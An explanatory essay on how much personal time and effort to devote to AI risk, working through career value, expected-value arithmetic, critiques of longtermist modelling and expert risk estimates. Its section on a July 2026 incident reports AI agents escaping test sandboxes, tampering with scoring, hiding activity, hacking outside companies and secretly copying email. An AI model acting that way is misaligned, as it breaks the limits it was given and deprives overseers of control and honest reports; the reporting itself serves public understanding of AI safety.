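# How much personal time and attention to give to AI risk

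## What the question is and the terms it needs

People who think that advanced AI may cause a catastrophe disagree about what one person should do about it. Some learn a little and carry on as before. Others give the subject a few hours a week, change jobs, or alter their plans for savings and children. They differ partly because they disagree about the size of the danger, but two people who think a catastrophe is equally likely can still disagree about what one person's effort is worth.

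Suppose a nurse works full time, has two children and can find about ten free hours a week. Over a fifty-week year that comes to 500 hours, a quarter of a full-time job. She has read that AI might be dangerous and thinks the claim could be right. She could spend the hours reading about it, writing to her elected representatives, or working extra shifts and giving the money to a research group. She could train in the evenings for a job in pandemic preparedness, where her hospital experience would be useful and where AI is a concern because it may help someone design a pathogen. She could also spend the time with her children, perhaps taking them swimming. Any time she gives to one of these leaves less for the others.

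### Three decisions

A person has to decide how much to know about AI risk, whether to work on it, and whether to rearrange their private life around it. These decisions depend on different facts, but they are easy to treat as one because a frightening article can seem to bear on all three.

Knowing takes the least time and attention. She can read for a few evenings without committing to anything more, and what she learns may help her vote or decide when to look again. But learning about AI risk is harder than it sounds. In *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, the journalist Jesse Singal calls this an exceptionally difficult time for the average person to follow the field, with smart people on both sides of the claim that AI might kill everyone.

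Whether a person should work on AI risk depends on what her work would change. If catastrophe were nearly certain and nothing she did could alter the odds, she would have no reason to spend any time on it. A much smaller danger could justify changing careers if few people were working on it and she had a skill they lacked.

Her private plans should depend on how likely a catastrophe or a great upheaval is, how soon it might come, and which choices she would regret. Her influence over the outcome hardly matters here. If she puts the chance of catastrophe before her retirement at 5%, she might reasonably change jobs because of it, but there is still a 95% chance that she will need a pension.

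### The terms

AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe because people lose control of it, someone misuses it, or a small group uses it to seize power. An example of misuse would be a terrorist cell building a biological weapon with a chatbot's guidance.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally severe and permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Benjamin Todd compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everyone. Only the second is existential. It is about 1% worse than the first if we count only people alive today, but vastly worse if we also count everyone who might have lived later. Much writing on AI risk appeals to those later generations, but the case for concern doesn't have to depend on them. Todd gives the example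 of Neel Nanda, a mathematics student who was sceptical of arguments from the far future but decided that advanced AI was a real risk to people alive now. Nanda went on to lead a research team at Google DeepMind.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can match people at nearly all economically valuable cognitive work. Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, compares it to the cash machine, which took over one task while bank tellers moved to others. AGI would be like a cash machine that also ran the bank's computer systems, contributed to its strategy and advised its customers, all for less than the staff cost. Some people use a stricter definition, under which AGI must be able to do every cognitive task a human can, so two people who give different dates for AGI may be expecting the same technology. Estimates of when AGI, or AI with comparable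 effects, will arrive are called timelines.

Expected value is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes. A one-in-ten chance of saving fifty patients has an expected value of five patients saved. Expected values become very large when everyone's life is at stake. Todd reckons that a 1% cut in the chance of a disaster that kills all of humanity is equivalent to saving about 80 million lives, one hundredth of 8 billion. A nurse with ten free hours can't reduce the risk by a whole percentage point, so finding the value of a single hour takes a formula with more inputs. Qureshi treats expected value as a useful indicator and advises tempering it with common sense and other rules of thumb.

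Marginal value is the good that one more hour, person or dollar does, given what others are already contributing. On a ward that needs ten nurses, the second nurse adds more than the eleventh. This is why Todd looks for problems that are neglected as well as large and solvable.

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. If the nurse takes a post that an equally good applicant would have filled, the work gets done about as well either way, and most of her impact comes from what the other applicant does instead.

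### Eighty thousand hours

Todd and the philosopher William MacAskill founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours in July 2011. It was called High Impact Careers for about a year, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of time or money. The charity's later name came from a paper by MacAskill on replaceability, the problem that an equally good applicant might have taken the same job. 80,000 Hours lists the paper among its early inspirations.

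A working life is roughly 80,000 hours. In Hear This Idea's *Ben Todd on Choosing a Career and Defining Longtermism*, Todd gets this number from 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. He concludes that if a person could find a career path even 1% better, it would in theory be worth spending up to 800 hours looking for it. On the Super Data Science Podcast's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era* (2026), he described the 800 hours as 20 weeks of full-time work.

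The 800 hours are a break-even point (strictly about 792, because time spent choosing comes out of the 80,000). This figure applies only if the search succeeds, the improvement lasts for the rest of the career, and the career is just starting. If the nurse is forty and plans to work another 25 years, she has 50,000 hours left, and a 1% improvement is worth 500 hours, or one year of her free time.

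Todd says 80,000 hours is the typical figure "maybe setting aside AI timelines". If AI takes over most paid work within ten years, she has about 20,000 working hours left, and 1% of that is 200 hours. Short timelines therefore reduce how long it makes sense to deliberate.

However, Todd thinks that the choice of which problem to work on can change a person's impact by far more than 1%, sometimes a hundredfold, and on that view even 800 hours is a modest amount of time to spend choosing. His book still treats over-preparing as a mistake as serious as acting too early. The nurse can easily justify some weeks of thought before changing career, but doesn't need them to decide whether to read one book.

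### Who has asked

The worry about AI is about as old as the computer. In 1951 Alan Turing wrote that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, and by 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good was describing an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. The timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* records both. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, trace the idea through Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay, which raised the possibility of human extinction, to the first institutions. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded one in 2000, at first to build safe advanced AI and only later to address its dangers. Nick Bostrom founded another at Oxford in 2005 and later brought the subject to a wider audience with his book *Superintelligence*. These writers mostly asked what machines would do, while *How can I reduce existential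 risk from AI?*, an early guide that cites papers from 2012, discussed what a reader could do. It advised people who mainly do preparatory work to also give perhaps $15 a month to strategy research or direct work, because people who only prepare may never get round to anything else.

In 2016, people whose work is to allocate money and careers took up the question. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), called AI risk an outstanding philanthropic opportunity. He promised to review after about a year how much senior staff time it should take. Also in 2016, 80,000 Hours decided that AI was the most likely cause of a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Todd recalls that a neural network had just mastered the board game Go much faster than expected.

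Karnofsky returned to the subject in 2021 with *The "most important century" blog post series* on his blog, Cold Takes. It argued that AI able to automate scientific and technological progress would more likely than not arrive this century, and that a radically unfamiliar future could follow very fast. He reported feeling urgency and confusion in about equal measure, and ended with a "Call to Vigilance" instead of a call to action. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) announced that the charity's proactive effort would go to helping people work on a safe transition to a world with AGI.

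The wider public joined the discussion from 2023, when hundreds of AI scientists and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models, and the subject was all over the news. Matt Shumer, an AI entrepreneur, wrote an essay on the pace of change for readers outside the industry. In *If AI could destroy us, why aren't we screaming?*, Oliver (2026) wrote that he had no expertise and felt he had little choice but to believe the experts. He asked how people should live with such claims, and noted that people around him in London were reading books.

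In October AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that eight in ten American adults wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, and 64% thought the technology was developing too fast. The Los Angeles Times' article on the poll, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota, as saying, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it, you know."

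### The main positions

Four answers come up often. They conflict less than they appear to, because each is mainly about one of the nurse's decisions. Someone can work on AI safety all week and still pay into a pension, and someone who thinks the alarm is overblown may still follow the field closely.

Qureshi argues for a career in AI risk, claiming that a role that really suits a person has a very good chance of being the most valuable thing that person could do, in expected value, though not everyone should drop what they are doing. This claim depends heavily on personal fit, the usual term for how well someone is likely to do in a role compared with others who could fill it. Todd would rather see a person take a superb opportunity on a second-tier problem than a mediocre one on the most pressing problem, and he notes that people who burn out achieve little on any problem.

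Karnofsky uses "vigilance" to mean staying informed and ready. He tells readers who accept his argument to take whatever actions are robustly good today and otherwise put themselves in a better position to act later, rather than rush into doing something and then move on. Rob Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, wants people who cannot change jobs to do more than stay ready. He says they should speak candidly to friends and family, post their views, contact their representatives, and start this week. MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky founded, makes similar suggestions in *Take Action*, from talking to co-workers to hosting conversations on a podcast, but grants that raising awareness cannot save the world on its own.

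Others live normally. Some do so because, like Theusch, they see nothing they could do. A person can also take the danger seriously and still think ordinary life should come first; people have raised families under the threat of nuclear war for some eighty years. The investor Albert Wenger (2026) comes close to this outlook in *Existential Risk*. He regards existential risks, such as nuclear weapons and large objects from space, as real, and focuses on how to stay sane while living with them.

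The last group resists alarm, which here means treating AI risk as an emergency that justifies large changes in a person's priorities. Some doubt the danger itself. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has called worries about extinction "preposterous", and in 2015 Andrew Ng, another leading researcher, compared fear of an AI takeover to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Others object mainly to where the attention goes. Arc Digital's *Fear of Hypothetical AI Scenarios Distract from the Real World Problems* accepts that existential risk deserves some attention, but argues that a fixation on apocalypse draws people away from the harms of existing AI and gives a convenient distraction to anyone who opposes proven ways of dealing with those harms.

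## How the value of an extra hour is worked out

Qureshi and the critics of alarm disagree partly about marginal value, which is how much good one more person or one more hour would do on AI risk or elsewhere. Nobody can observe this quantity, so people usually split it into three parts that are easier to guess and multiply the guesses together.

Karnofsky developed this method around 2013 for GiveWell Labs, the project that became Open Philanthropy. In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, an Oxford mathematician, gave the three parts exact definitions, which 80,000 Hours adopted.

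### Three ratios

Scale is the good that would come from solving the problem. Tractability is how much of the problem extra effort would solve. Neglectedness is high when few people are working on the problem already. EA Forum's *ITN framework* writes them as ratios (it uses "importance" for scale, hence the I):

- scale = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
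- neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ one extra person or dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources", which leaves the good done per extra person or dollar. The same calculation gives the good done per extra hour if resources are measured in hours.

Suppose falls injure 200 patients a year at the nurse's hospital, and four people work on preventing them. Solving 1% of the problem would spare two patients. A fifth person would raise the effort by 25%. If every 1% of extra effort solves 0.2% of the problem, the fifth person solves 5% of it and spares ten patients a year.

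The units cancel whatever the numbers are, so nobody learns anything from the formula until they put numbers in. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* calls the formula without numbers "assumption-free" for this reason. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* warns that defining the problem one way for scale and another way for neglectedness gives a wrong answer. For example, someone who counts every harm AI might do, but only the researchers trying to keep AI under human control, makes AI risk look more neglected than it is.

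### Logarithmic returns

The first people to work on a problem tend to take the easiest opportunities. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* gives the example of childhood vaccination. Expanding it in sub-Saharan Africa in the 2000s would have saved a life for about $300, in 2025 dollars. Organisations such as Gavi have largely taken those opportunities, and the cheapest life-saving programmes now cost around $3,000 per life.

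The value of an extra hour depends on how quickly returns fall. People who use the framework often assume logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of effort produces the same gain. On that assumption, going from 100 workers to 200 achieves as much as going from 5,000 to 10,000, so the average newcomer to the smaller field achieves fifty times as much as the average newcomer to the larger one.

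Cotton-Barratt derives this from ignorance. Take a problem that yields nothing until someone solves it, and suppose that solving it could take anything from 1,000 workers to a million. A person with no reason to favour any part of that range should think the answer is as likely to lie between 1,000 and 2,000 as between 2,000 and 4,000, or between 500,000 and a million. There are about ten doublings between a thousand and a million, so each has about a one-in-ten chance of being the one that solves the problem. If x is the least effort that could be enough and y the most, then

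chance of success with effort z = log(z ÷ x) ÷ log(y ÷ x)

and one extra unit of effort adds a chance of about 1 ÷ (z × ln(y ÷ x)). Doubling z halves the value of the next unit.

Cotton-Barratt gets a similar result for a whole field, which usually contains many problems. Imagine ten problems that take one year of work each, ten that take ten years and ten that take a hundred, all equally worth solving. Solving the first group takes ten years of work, the second a hundred and the third a thousand. Each group takes ten times as much work as the one before, and solving it does the same amount of good. Some historical evidence fits this pattern. Cotton-Barratt points out that the number of new drugs approved in the United States each year has stayed roughly level while spending on finding them has grown exponentially, though other causes may have contributed.

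The logarithmic assumption is weakest at the beginning and end of a field. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler which found that the number of first-rate contributors to a young field grew with the square root of the total number of contributors, which is faster than a logarithm. If AI risk research is still young, a newcomer may add more than the logarithmic formula implies. People can also do without the assumption when they understand a problem's structure well enough. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of the COVID-19 vaccine. Doubling a $1 million budget would have barely raised the chance of vaccinating billions of people, while doubling a $100 billion budget would have raised it considerably.

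### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose 5,000 people will work on AI risk over the next five years, and their work in those years decides whether a catastrophe happens. Suppose also that doubling their number would remove a tenth of the risk. With logarithmic returns, one extra worker removes

0.1 × log₂(5,001 ÷ 5,000) ≈ 0.000029

or about 0.0029% of the risk. (Sharing the tenth equally among 5,000 newcomers would give 0.002% each. The first newcomer gets more than an equal share because returns diminish, and the last gets about 0.0014%.)

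In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the risk was 5%. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, a 5% risk means 400 million expected deaths. The worker removes 0.0029% of that, which saves about 11,500 lives in expectation. A group of forecasters with strong track records gave a median of 0.38%, which lowers the number of lives saved to about 880. If doubling the field would also remove only a thousandth of the risk instead of a tenth, the worker saves about 9.

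Suppose a donor keeps her job and gives $6,000 a year for five years to a charity that distributes mosquito nets. GiveWell looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, and its *Our Top Charities* puts the average cost of saving a life through the Against Malaria Foundation at $5,500 for the money GiveWell directed there in 2022–2024. At that cost, her $30,000 saves about 5.5 lives. If she can find a programme that saves a life for the $3,000 that 80,000 Hours quotes, she saves ten.

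| Illustrative case, over five years | Expected lives saved | Per hour of work |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk 5%, doubling the field removes a tenth | 11,500 | 1.2 |
| AI risk 0.38%, doubling removes a tenth | 880 | 0.09 |
| AI risk 0.38%, doubling removes a thousandth | 9 | 0.0009 |
| $30,000 to malaria nets | 5.5 | – |

The last column assumes a 2,000-hour working year. The 1.2 lives an hour in the first row is for a trained person in a full-time job, so it doesn't show that the nurse should never take another evening off. Her ten free hours a week come to 2,500 over five years. Suppose that, without training, she achieves a tenth as much per hour as a full-time worker. In the middle case (0.38% risk, a tenth of it removed), she would save about 22 expected lives. If she instead spent those hours on extra shifts at $40 an hour after tax and gave the money to buy nets, she would save about 18,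 which is too close to 22 to tell which option is better.

80,000 Hours scores problems on a scale where two points mean a tenfold difference. It is reasonably confident in a ranking only when the scores differ by at least four points, or a hundredfold, and treats a gap of up to three points as closer to a toss-up. The full-time worker's lead over the donor is well above the hundredfold threshold in the first row, at a factor of about 2,100, and above it in the second, at a factor of 160. The two are tied in the third row, and even that may overstate the AI worker's impact, because malaria kills mostly young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person a catastrophe would kill.

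### The inputs that matter most

Using a 5% risk instead of 0.38% changes the answer thirteenfold. The answer also depends on the size of the field. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control (making AI pursue the aims people intend, and keeping it in check if it doesn't). Using 1,000 workers instead of 5,000 would make every AI figure five times larger, provided the calculation included only the part of the risk those people work on. *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives the size of the field too much weight.

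Tractability is the input that can vary most and the hardest to check. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* uses a baseline in which each doubling of effort solves a tenth of the problem, and argues that most problems are within a factor of ten of that in either direction. If a problem were ten times less tractable than the baseline, solving a tenth of it would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the present effort, and few solvable problems seem that hard. The third row of the table assumes tractability ten times lower still. Solving a tenth of the risk would then take a hundred doublings, which, starting from 5,000 workers, would require more people than will ever exist.

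This argument suggests that the third row is too pessimistic, except when a problem is impossible or nobody has a plan for attacking it. The mathematician Richard Hamming said that he and his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on time travel or antigravity, however valuable success would have been, because they had no way to approach them. A commenter quotes Rob Bensinger as saying that MIRI sees no "promising angle of attack on the core problem" of AI risk. Anyone who agrees has reason to take the third row seriously.

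MIRI's position also shows why multiplying averages can give the wrong answer. Its staff think the danger is very large and very hard to reduce, and these beliefs are linked, because AI that is hard to control is more dangerous. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* gives the example of a box that holds one of two puzzles, chosen by a coin toss. One pays $1,000 but is practically impossible, and the other pays $1 and is trivial. The average prize is about $500 and the average chance of solving the puzzle is about a half. Multiplying these values an hour spent on the box at about $250, but it is worth less than a dollar.

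The same thing can happen in the worked example. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In one, the risk is 9.9% and doubling the field removes 1% of that risk. In the other, the risk is 0.1% and doubling the field removes 19% of it. The average risk is still 5% and the average share removed is still 10%, but an extra worker now saves about 1,400 expected lives instead of 11,500, because most of the danger is in the world where work achieves little.

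The example also assumes that the next five years decide the outcome. If the 25,000 worker-years turn out to be only a tenth of all the work done before the matter is settled, one person's five years would count for a tenth as much, and the first row would fall to about 1,150. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 therefore has a weaker case for working on the problem now than someone who expects it in 2030, even if they agree about everything else.

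The 8 billion figure is also generous, because the researchers' 5% covers permanent and severe loss of human control as well as extinction, and people go on living in some of those futures. The formula also doesn't account for work that makes matters worse, so an honest estimate has to subtract something for that.

### Counting future generations

The sum so far includes only people alive today. To add later generations, 80,000 Hours uses figures it calls oversimplified. It assumes one generation per century for 100 million years, which makes a million future generations. If each has 8 billion people, the first row rises from 11,500 to 11.5 billion expected lives and the third from 9 to about 9 million. Both totals are so much larger than the donor's 5.5 lives that the argument about tractability no longer affects the choice.

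The philosopher David Thorstad thinks calculations like this are badly wrong. Murphy (2024) collects Thorstad's criticisms in *Sensitive assumptions in longtermist modeling*, and two of Thorstad's own papers set out the main ones. One of them, *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), argues that a high risk of extinction makes it harder to claim that reducing the risk has astronomical value.

Let v be the value of a century in which humanity survives, and r the risk of extinction in each century, which for now stays the same. The expected value of the future is

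v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

Suppose someone cuts this century's risk, r, by a fraction f without changing the risk in later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. If one century is worth v, surviving this one is worth v ÷ r, which includes this century and everything expected after it. The expected gain is therefore (f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v, which doesn't depend on r. The most anyone could gain, by eliminating this century's risk, is v, the value of one century.

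This is because a high risk makes it more likely that there will be a catastrophe to avert this century, but it also shortens the future of the people saved, who face the same risk in each later century.

In the worked example f is 0.0029%, so if a century is worth 8 billion lives, one worker is worth about 230,000 lives, at both 5% and 0.38%. That is twenty times the figure in the first row of the table and a tiny fraction of 11.5 billion. If tractability were a hundred times lower, the worker would still be worth about 2,300 lives, about 400 times what the donor saves. Thorstad's model therefore removes the astronomical numbers but doesn't show that the nurse should buy nets.

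The astronomical numbers return if the danger is temporary. If humanity can get through a "time of perils" and then enjoy very low risk for a very long time, surviving this century is worth a great deal more. But for the future to last a million centuries on average, the later risk must be about one in a million per century. Thorstad examines several reasons for expecting such a fall, including growing wealth, growing wisdom and settlements in space, and finds none of them strong enough. People worried about AI suggest another reason, which is that a well-behaved superintelligence would keep every other danger in check. This could be right, but most of them say they can't predict what a superintelligence would do next decade, and their argument requires confidence about what it would do for a million centuries.

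His *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024) describes three errors in published estimates. One is confusing the risk in a particular period with the risk over all time. Bostrom has argued that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives, based on a future in which people live on Earth for a billion years. But to have even that small a chance (one in 100 million) of lasting a billion years, humanity would need to keep its average risk below about two in a million per century. No one's career could achieve this, because a person working today mostly affects the risk today.

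A second error is to ignore other extinction risks. If pandemics, wars and everything else carry a combined extinction risk of 10% per century, a humanity that survives AI can expect roughly ten more centuries. A third error is to assume, as estimates often do, that there will be about as many people as the Earth, or the galaxy, could support. Birth rates in many countries are already too low to keep their populations level.

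These objections seriously weaken the 11.5 billion figure but barely affect the 11,500, which counts only people alive now and so doesn't depend on a forecast of the next million centuries.

### Tiny probabilities

Another objection is that even if the sums are right, we shouldn't act on them. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), Bostrom imagines a mugger without a gun who asks the philosopher Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with something worth more. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger raises the offer until the reward is so large that even a tiny chance he is honest gives it a higher expected value than the wallet, and Pascal hands the wallet over. Most people conclude that a rule is bad if it lets anyone take Pascal's money by promising a big enough reward.

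Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that a tiny chance of a sufficiently good outcome is better than a certainty of a modest one. Hayden Wilkinson accepts it in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) because he thinks the alternatives are worse. A 99.9% chance of saving ten lives seems better than saving one life for certain. Multiplying the chance by 0.999 again, and the lives by ten, seems to make the gamble better still. After about 21,000 such steps, the chance is below one in a billion. If each gamble is better than the one before, and "better than" carries along the chain, then the last gamble must be better than saving one life for certain. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say that at some step that small a reduction in the chance outweighs any number of extra lives, or deny that "better than" carries along the chain. Wilkinson finds both very hard to accept.

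He has a strong point, but the argument provides no way to work out how likely the mugger is to keep his promise. Someone who says "one in a quadrillion" has made up the number, and multiplying it by an enormous reward makes the result depend mainly on that guess. A person could accept the logic of fanaticism and still keep the wallet because the odds are invented.

Many people who work on AI risk reply that none of this applies to them. They think the chance of catastrophe is several per cent, far more than the chance that the mugger is honest, and they are trying to protect people who already exist. The first row of the table supports them, since it assumes a 5% risk and counts only the 8 billion people alive today, and its result is still 2,100 times the donor's.

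But a person choosing how to spend her time needs to know how much she can reduce the danger, and the reply addresses only how large it is. In the first row, one full-time worker lowers the chance of catastrophe from 5% to about 4.99986%, so the chance that her five years of work prevent a catastrophe is about one in 700,000. In the second row it is one in 9 million, and in the third, one in 900 million. The donor, by contrast, can be fairly sure that her nets save someone.

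People often act on chances of that size. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American voter had about a one-in-60-million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election, and few people would call voting fanatical. Each vote has a tiny effect because many people share the work, and the same is true of one person working on AI risk. If 5,000 newcomers doubled the field, they would cut the risk from 5% to 4.5%. Together they would have a one-in-200 chance of preventing the catastrophe, and a group that could act together would not ignore a chance that large. The mugger's offer is different because a thousand people handing him their wallets would have no better chance of success than one person would.

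The comparison with voting only partly helps in the first two rows. The nurse decides only for herself, and a person who thinks she may ignore any chance below one in a million will act in the first row but not the second, even if she agrees that the group should go ahead. The evidence about elections is also better, because pollsters can estimate how close a vote will be. The figure of one in 9 million comes from a smooth curve drawn over a problem whose difficulty nobody knows to within a factor of ten. An error too small to matter in a judgment about the whole field could cancel or reverse an effect this small.

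*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* recommends "moderate fatalism", in which a person expects not to make the difference but works on the problem anyway if the small change in the odds is worth the effort. This seems about right for someone who believes the first row. For someone who believes the third, the net charity is almost certain to save about as many lives, so there is little reason to gamble on AI instead. Someone who would choose AI in the third row only because of a million future generations is much closer to Pascal's position.

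## How serious the danger is, and the case against alarm

The worked example gave very different answers for a 5% and a 0.38% risk of catastrophe. The people behind those figures disagree about what will happen once AI can do most of the work people do. Qureshi makes the case for concern in steps, which helps show where a sceptic would start to disagree.

### The argument for concern

The argument begins with the claim that AI could replace human labour in the fields that matter most to the economy. In mid-2023 the best models did only slightly better than guessing on a set of PhD-level science questions, but since early 2025 many have beaten human experts on them. A senior engineer at Google reported that Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, took an hour to produce a prototype of a system her team had spent a year exploring.

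Replacing that much labour would transform society. The plough let farmers grow more food per person, which freed others to work metal, write and govern. The steam engine brought similarly large changes. But in both cases people still had to develop and apply each new idea, which limited how fast the world changed. AI that did this work itself would remove that limit.

Qureshi thinks the change could also be very fast, because companies can copy software. A new nurse takes years to train, but a company that has built one AI engineer can run as many copies as its computers allow. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI, estimated in October 2025 that companies such as OpenAI had enough hardware for about seven million "digital workers" doing the tasks AI was already good at. Its 90% confidence interval ran from 400,000 to 300 million. If some of the copies worked on AI research, they could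 start the intelligence explosion that Good described. Some researchers think this could produce a century of progress in a decade.

The last step is that a change this fast would bring dangers that institutions aren't ready for. It would make loss of control and misuse harder to prevent, and a small group with a vast AI workforce could seize power without the cooperation of many other people. Qureshi points out that about 50 years passed between the first scientific warnings about global warming and the Paris Agreement. If a century of new technology arrived in a decade, governments would have a tenth of the usual time to respond to each development.

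Qureshi accepts that this chain could break. Shortages of chips, energy or data could slow the research. Physical work and projects that last for months could take much longer to automate, and might hold up everything else. Progress may also depend on changes in institutions and culture that extra labour can't speed up. But some of the dangers don't depend on the whole chain, since a terrorist could use a system that was good at biology even if it was bad at everything else.

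Suppose the nurse gives each of the four steps a 60% chance of being right, provided the earlier ones are. The chance that all four are right is then 0.6⁴, or about 13%. A catastrophe also requires people to fail to deal with the dangers. If she puts the chance of that at 40%, her estimate of the overall risk is about 5%, and if she puts it at 3%, her estimate is about 0.4%. Two people can therefore agree on every step of Qureshi's argument and still differ as much as the AI researchers and the forecasters do, because one has much more faith in people's ability to keep AI under control.

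### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents, programs that take a series of actions towards a goal with little human help, and put each in its own sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. According to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* (2026), some tasks were effectively impossible to complete as OpenAI intended, and the agents began looking for other ways to satisfy the test. They found a way to exchange messages, divided up the work and shared what they discovered. Some tried to interfere with the scoring, and others looked for ways to hide their activity. They also found a way onto the internet.

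The agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside the company on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026). The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026) describes a swarm of some 1,200 agents that left tens of thousands of messages on secret message boards. Early reports said that the agents were stealing the answers to their test, but the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that the agents hacked the site to find out how the test graded them.

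Nobody had told the agents to attack another company. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers who investigated, said that the model knew it should not attack Hugging Face and that doing so broke the rules. His remark comes from a New York Times analysis, which enikos.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη αρχίζει να ξεφεύγει από τον ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports in Greek. If he is right, the agents did not simply misunderstand their instructions.

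Anthropic later disclosed that its agents had hacked four companies, and Meta that its agents had hacked one. OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had attacked RubyGems, a repository of code that much of the software industry uses. The researchers who uncovered that attack said the agents had uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages, while OpenAI called the agents' actions "benign". In November OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though the agent never ran them.

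Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October, after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). By November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. The decision to shelve the earlier model is mildly reassuring, because testing found a fault before the public got the product. The quick arrival of a successor is harder to interpret, because engineers may have fixed the fault or competition may have cut the delay short.

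The July attack is the more important evidence. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* (2026) calls it the first publicly known case of an autonomous AI system designing and carrying out an attack of this kind. In June, a sceptic could still reasonably say that nobody had seen AI agents work together for days, against the rules, to break into an outside company. The attack also showed that a leading AI company could fail to contain its own models and take days to notice.

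It is harder to say how much closer the attack brings a catastrophe. Paul Christiano helped invent a method that made ChatGPT possible, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and used to head safety at the US government's main AI agency. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argues that the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The differences he names are that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Ajeya Cotra, another investigator, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

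But the missing parts may account for most of the difficulty. The agents in July had to get past the defences of a few companies for a few days. Agents attempting a takeover would have to beat governments that were trying to stop them, and keep the power stations and data centres running afterwards.

The attack is also evidence about OpenAI's precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan think known methods of control would have prevented it, which makes it weaker evidence that nobody can control such systems. This is only partly comforting, because it depends on the companies building the most capable AI to use those methods.

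Damage doesn't require a hostile mind either. *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok* (Azhar, 2026) compares the recent incidents with the Morris worm, a small program that a graduate student released in 1988. Within a day it had infected some 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet, and many of them became too overloaded to work. Computer scientists then set up an emergency response team, and the internet recovered. An AI agent is more worrying than the worm because it can look for another way in when the first one fails.

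We can estimate how far the attack should change someone's mind. Suppose an incident like this is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. The ratio can't be enormous, because careless companies would have accidents in both worlds. Someone who thought catastrophe was 5% likely, or odds of 1 to 19, should now put the odds at 3 to 19, or about 14%. Someone who started at 0.38% should move to about 1.1%. Both should be more worried than they were in June, but their estimates still differ by a factor of twelve.

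### What the probability estimates are worth

The 0.38% comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 to study why people disagree about such risks. AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events, put it at 0.38%. Both groups gave powerful AI about a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, so they mostly disagreed about what would happen after that.

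The 5% comes from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of human extinction or a comparable disaster, and between a third and a half gave 10% or more. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity in the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called that figure "not unreasonable".

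| Who | What they were estimating | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster | median of at least 5% |
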